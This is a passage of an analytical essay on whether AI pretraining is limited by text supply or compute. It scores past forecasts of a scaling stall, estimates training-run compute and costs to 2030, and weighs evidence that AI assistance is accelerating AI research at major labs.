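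A developer can control these conditions when it generates the text itself, but not when model output reaches it through the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That would be about 45 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, although most of it presumably never appears on public pages. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated web text to reduce the risk of collapse.

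A company can probably avoid model collapse by keeping its old crawls and mixing real text with synthetic text. A milder drop in variety would be harder to notice, because many rare facts could disappear from a model's output with little change in its average loss or benchmark scores. Most of the reassuring experiments also used small models and covered only one or two generations, while companies may keep training new models on older models' output for many years.

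### Turning compute into training text

Once text is scarce, a company cannot treat compute and data as separate purchases. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, extra compute eventually stopped helping when the amount of text was fixed, however they divided the compute between model size and passes over the text. A company in that position needs new text or a better method to benefit from more chips, and most ways of getting new text also use chips.

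Rewriting a page takes relatively little compute when the rewriter is much smaller than the model that trains on its output. Generating a token with a 12-billion-parameter model adds about 8% to the compute for training V4 Pro on that token, and reading the original page adds roughly another 8%. For the largest models, the compute used for rewriting therefore matters much less than whether they still learn anything from another version of a page.

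Paying people to write new text would cost far more than generating it with a model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Generating that much text with a 3-billion-parameter model would cost $1 million to $3 million at Tramel's estimated prices, or about $20 million at the price Arcee AI seems to have paid for its synthetic tokens. But people could write down things that appear nowhere on the web, which a model that rewrites existing text mostly can't do.

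Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a program can check a proof or run code. A model can then produce new solutions, and the developer can keep the correct ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic problems. In subjects without such a check, developers can use compute to get more out of the existing text, but new facts still have to come from people, measurements or experiments.

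## Forecasts that pretraining would stall, and the compute for the next runs

In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that he expected pretraining to end, mainly because the supply of text is limited. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet. Over the previous month, The Information had reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion (later released as GPT-4.5), improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg had reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of their developers' hopes.

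| Date | Forecast or claim | What would count as success | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Press: larger models are bringing smaller gains at three companies | The next large models disappoint, and base models stop improving | Right about GPT-4.5, wrong about a lasting stall |
| December 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining as we know it will end | Companies stop gaining from larger runs (no date given) | Has not happened |
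| 2025 | Bob McGrew: pretraining is waiting for reasoning to catch up | Companies return to pretraining once RL gets expensive | Right about OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Epoch AI: GPT-6 will probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 | A higher estimate for GPT-6 | Right, by about four times |
| Autumn 2025 | Josh You: no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 | No such run by the end of 2026 | Probably right, but narrowly |
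| November 2025 | Oriol Vinyals: pretraining has no wall in sight | Base models keep improving | Right so far |
| November 2025 | Sutskever: another hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform AI | A run that large disappoints | Untested |

Epoch AI's forecast is the clearest success. Epoch expected that OpenAI would no longer be able to scale RL cheaply, so it would return to runs that used more compute in total. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about twice the top of the range for GPT-4.5. But the forecast was about total compute, and if half of Astra's went into RL, its pretraining could still have been no larger than GPT-4.5's.

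You's forecast, which he gave to Transformer, is harder to judge. Astra's estimate is only 6% below 10²⁷ FLOP, but it includes RL, which his threshold doesn't. A larger run may also exist, because Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

Sutskever's forecasts are hard to score. His 2024 forecast that pretraining "as we know it" would end had no date, and almost any change of method would fulfill it. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel a year later, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Astra used perhaps four times GPT-4.5's compute, so nobody has tried an increase that large.

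Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 to better pretraining as well as post-training. Loss later fell at OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits his optimism, but the evidence about Gemini is his word. At the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz was still calling on Google to publish its losses.

### What "scaling is dead" could mean

People who said that scaling had hit a wall could have meant that the scaling law had broken, so that more compute no longer lowered the loss as predicted, that the law held but the gain was too small for the price, or that other methods were cheaper for the time being. Larger runs would be pointless if the law had broken, but only delayed if other methods were temporarily cheaper.

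There is some evidence that GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, lists losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents and an unavoidable loss between 0.50 and 0.68, that drop should require only 1.5 to 2.1 times the compute, but GPT-4.5 probably used six to ten times as much as GPT-4o. Better data or more code in GPT-4o's training could explain part of the shortfall. The exponents also come from general text, so they may not apply exactly to these losses.

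A lasting break is much less likely. OpenAI's latest unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes a similar unreleased model at Anthropic from November, with a much lower loss than its predecessors and clearly better capability scores than Claude Fable 5.2. These falls show that base models had plenty of room to improve, though they don't prove that the old curve held exactly, because better data and methods contributed to them.

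The complaint about price was right in 2025. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scores 137, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 score 142.5 and 149, even though their base models predict text less well. Anthropic got similar gains without a better base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

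That also supports the view of McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same gain. OpenAI's larger training run in 2026 is what one would expect once the early increases in RL that took little compute had run out.

Anthropic's models don't fit as neatly. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心, he included models that had advanced the frontier. 10²⁶ FLOP is under half of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and about a tenth of Astra's. If Claude Mythos also took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the guess of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Over eight months of progress in two* is at least ten times too high. The square-root rule would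 then give Mythos at most about 4 trillion parameters, instead of nearly 13 trillion.

McCandlish said "most", so Mythos may be an exception. Even so, Anthropic evidently kept finding cheaper ways to improve its models after OpenAI had returned to very large runs. The evidence supports the claims that in 2024 and 2025 pretraining was too expensive for what it added and that other methods were temporarily cheaper. How long those methods stayed cheaper seems to depend on the company.

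### From chips to a training run

A cluster's speed becomes a compute budget once one multiplies it by the length of the run and by the share of its peak speed that it actually reaches. Vladimir Nesov put the largest training systems at about 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 2024 and 10²¹ in 2026. The 2024 figure is equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. Running them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at a third of their peak speed gives

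10²⁰ × 1/3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is close to the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.5 times as many as an H100.

| System | Peak FLOP per second | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Astra's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 |
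| 400,000 Blackwell chips | 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| Ten times as large again | 10²² | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 31 |

The estimate for Astra agrees well with this arithmetic. OpenAI says it trained Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, and 100,000 of them would need about 130 days to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the next run might use 400,000. Nesov's figure for 2026 therefore looks right for the system that may train Astra's successor, but about four times too high for the one that trained Astra.

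The compute used for OpenAI's training runs has grown more slowly than the long-run trend for notable models, which is 4.3-fold a year. Estimated compute rose about 4.3-fold between the releases of GPT-4.5 and Astra, which were just over a year and a half apart. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, You told Transformer, though it would take an ambitious fivefold increase in capacity every year. OpenAI has missed that pace, since Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4 and used 47 times as much compute.

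Companies also can't give all their chips to one run. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers in 2025, and experiments needed much of the rest. Serving also limits model size. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicted that OpenAI couldn't replace GPT-5 with a larger flagship until it had enough of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, in mid to late 2026. Google and Amazon already had systems with 6 to 8 terabytes of linked memory, against about 1 terabyte in Nvidia's older servers. Astra came out in September 2026, so the timing was right if Astra is as much larger than GPT-5 as rumoured.

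### Power, money and text to 2030

A system of 400,000 Blackwell chips needs about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the same efficiency, a system ten times as fast would need 10 gigawatts, but newer chips will reduce that. Nvidia's later Rubin chips might train models from 2028 to 2030 in 2-gigawatt systems. Outside estimates for these systems are up to about 900 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Reaching that in a 100-day run would require about three times as many operations per watt as Blackwell provides. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic could provide much of the increase.

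At GPT-4.5's estimated price per operation, a run of 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $5 billion, more than half of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on all research compute in 2025. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost $30 billion, or $15 billion if the price per operation halved by then.

Companies have been investing on that scale. In 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres, Alphabet raised its capital spending plans to $85 billion, and OpenAI signed deals that could cost it more than $1 trillion over time. But even if the price of compute halved once more, a run with another tenfold increase in compute would cost about $75 billion. A company whose final runs took up a fifth of its research compute would then spend nearly $400 billion on research compute, which would probably require annual revenue approaching $1 trillion. Without such revenue, the growth of training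 runs should slow around 2030.

The supply of text may become a constraint sooner. The run that 400,000 Blackwell chips could complete in 100 days is about half the size at which Nesov expects text to start limiting training. The 2-gigawatt run is three times that size. One more large step therefore looks possible with known methods and existing text. The step after it would need a lot of repeated text, synthetic text or better data efficiency, even if the chips and electricity were available.

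### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki expects pretraining to improve quickly, and not only because of larger clusters. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the fullest account of Pachocki's reasons. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could produce results in similarly quick succession, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. An "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could then come as soon as 2027.

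The analogy is reasonable, but a model can check a proof by reasoning alone, while a new training method usually has to be tested in experiments, and some methods work only in large runs. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since Pachocki says only that the avalanche could conceivably come that early.

His expectation that new capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is easier to test, although he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI two and a half months at the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, or about eight months at its average rate since GPT-4. OpenAI should therefore reach the range in 2027 unless progress slows sharply or it agrees to stop at a limit.

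Compute alone might be enough to lower the loss from 0.732 to 0.69. If the model at 0.732 took about as much compute as Astra and the unavoidable loss is 0.50, reaching 0.69 would take about three times as much, which 400,000 Blackwell chips could supply. If the unavoidable loss is 0.60, it would take nearly nine times as much, and better data or methods would have to make up the difference.

Others expect more from RL or data. McGrew saw a lot of "low-hanging fruit" left in reasoning, and Vinyals called post-training a "total greenfield". Epoch AI warned that shortages of good pretraining text and of RL tasks could hold companies back even if they had enough chips. The views that RL will dominate and that data will dominate overlap, because RL tasks are also a kind of data. People or models have to design each task and a reliable way to score it.

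### AI systems that do the research

Pachocki's forecast depends partly on AI systems doing more of the research. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

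The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's statement that it saw none that would prevent a further speed-up.

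Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. They must improve three times as fast if they supply half of the normal growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds.

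Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the multiplier at about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which

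software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a 44% share, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. This seems a fair objection to how METR divides the credit, but it doesn't make the speed-up smaller. nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply scaled up reasoning RL a year after OpenAI would be a stronger objection, since that kind of gain happens only once.

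In a footnote that Kanchwala reports, OpenAI's Pachocki credits the fast fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. That supports gw's view that two years of ordinary research arrived at once. Pachocki adds that AI already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

### Whether automation favours data or model design

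The clearest public measurements are of engineering. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* code reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A large training run can't gain nearly that much, because if its chips already work at a third of their peak speed, perfect code would make it only three times faster. Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

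Data selection looks well suited to automation. Agents can test hundreds of filters in small, cheap runs, as Ryan Greenblatt argued after Patel and Han's experiment, and rankings of filters carry over fairly well to somewhat larger models. Agents can also write RL tasks and the programs that check them. But selection only works on text that already exists, and agents may have trouble telling good new text from bad in subjects where no program can check an answer.

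Improvements to model design that help only in large runs are harder to test, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for chips. Davidson accepts that this hinders rapid progress through software alone, though he thinks the effect is small. Larger clusters will ease the constraint. A system with 400,000 Blackwell chips could repeat a run of GPT-4's size in about 17 hours, so a company willing to take the chips from other work could try a new design at that scale several times a week. Automation will therefore probably speed up data selection first. Its effect on model design will probably grow as companies get enough chips to test improvements at scale.
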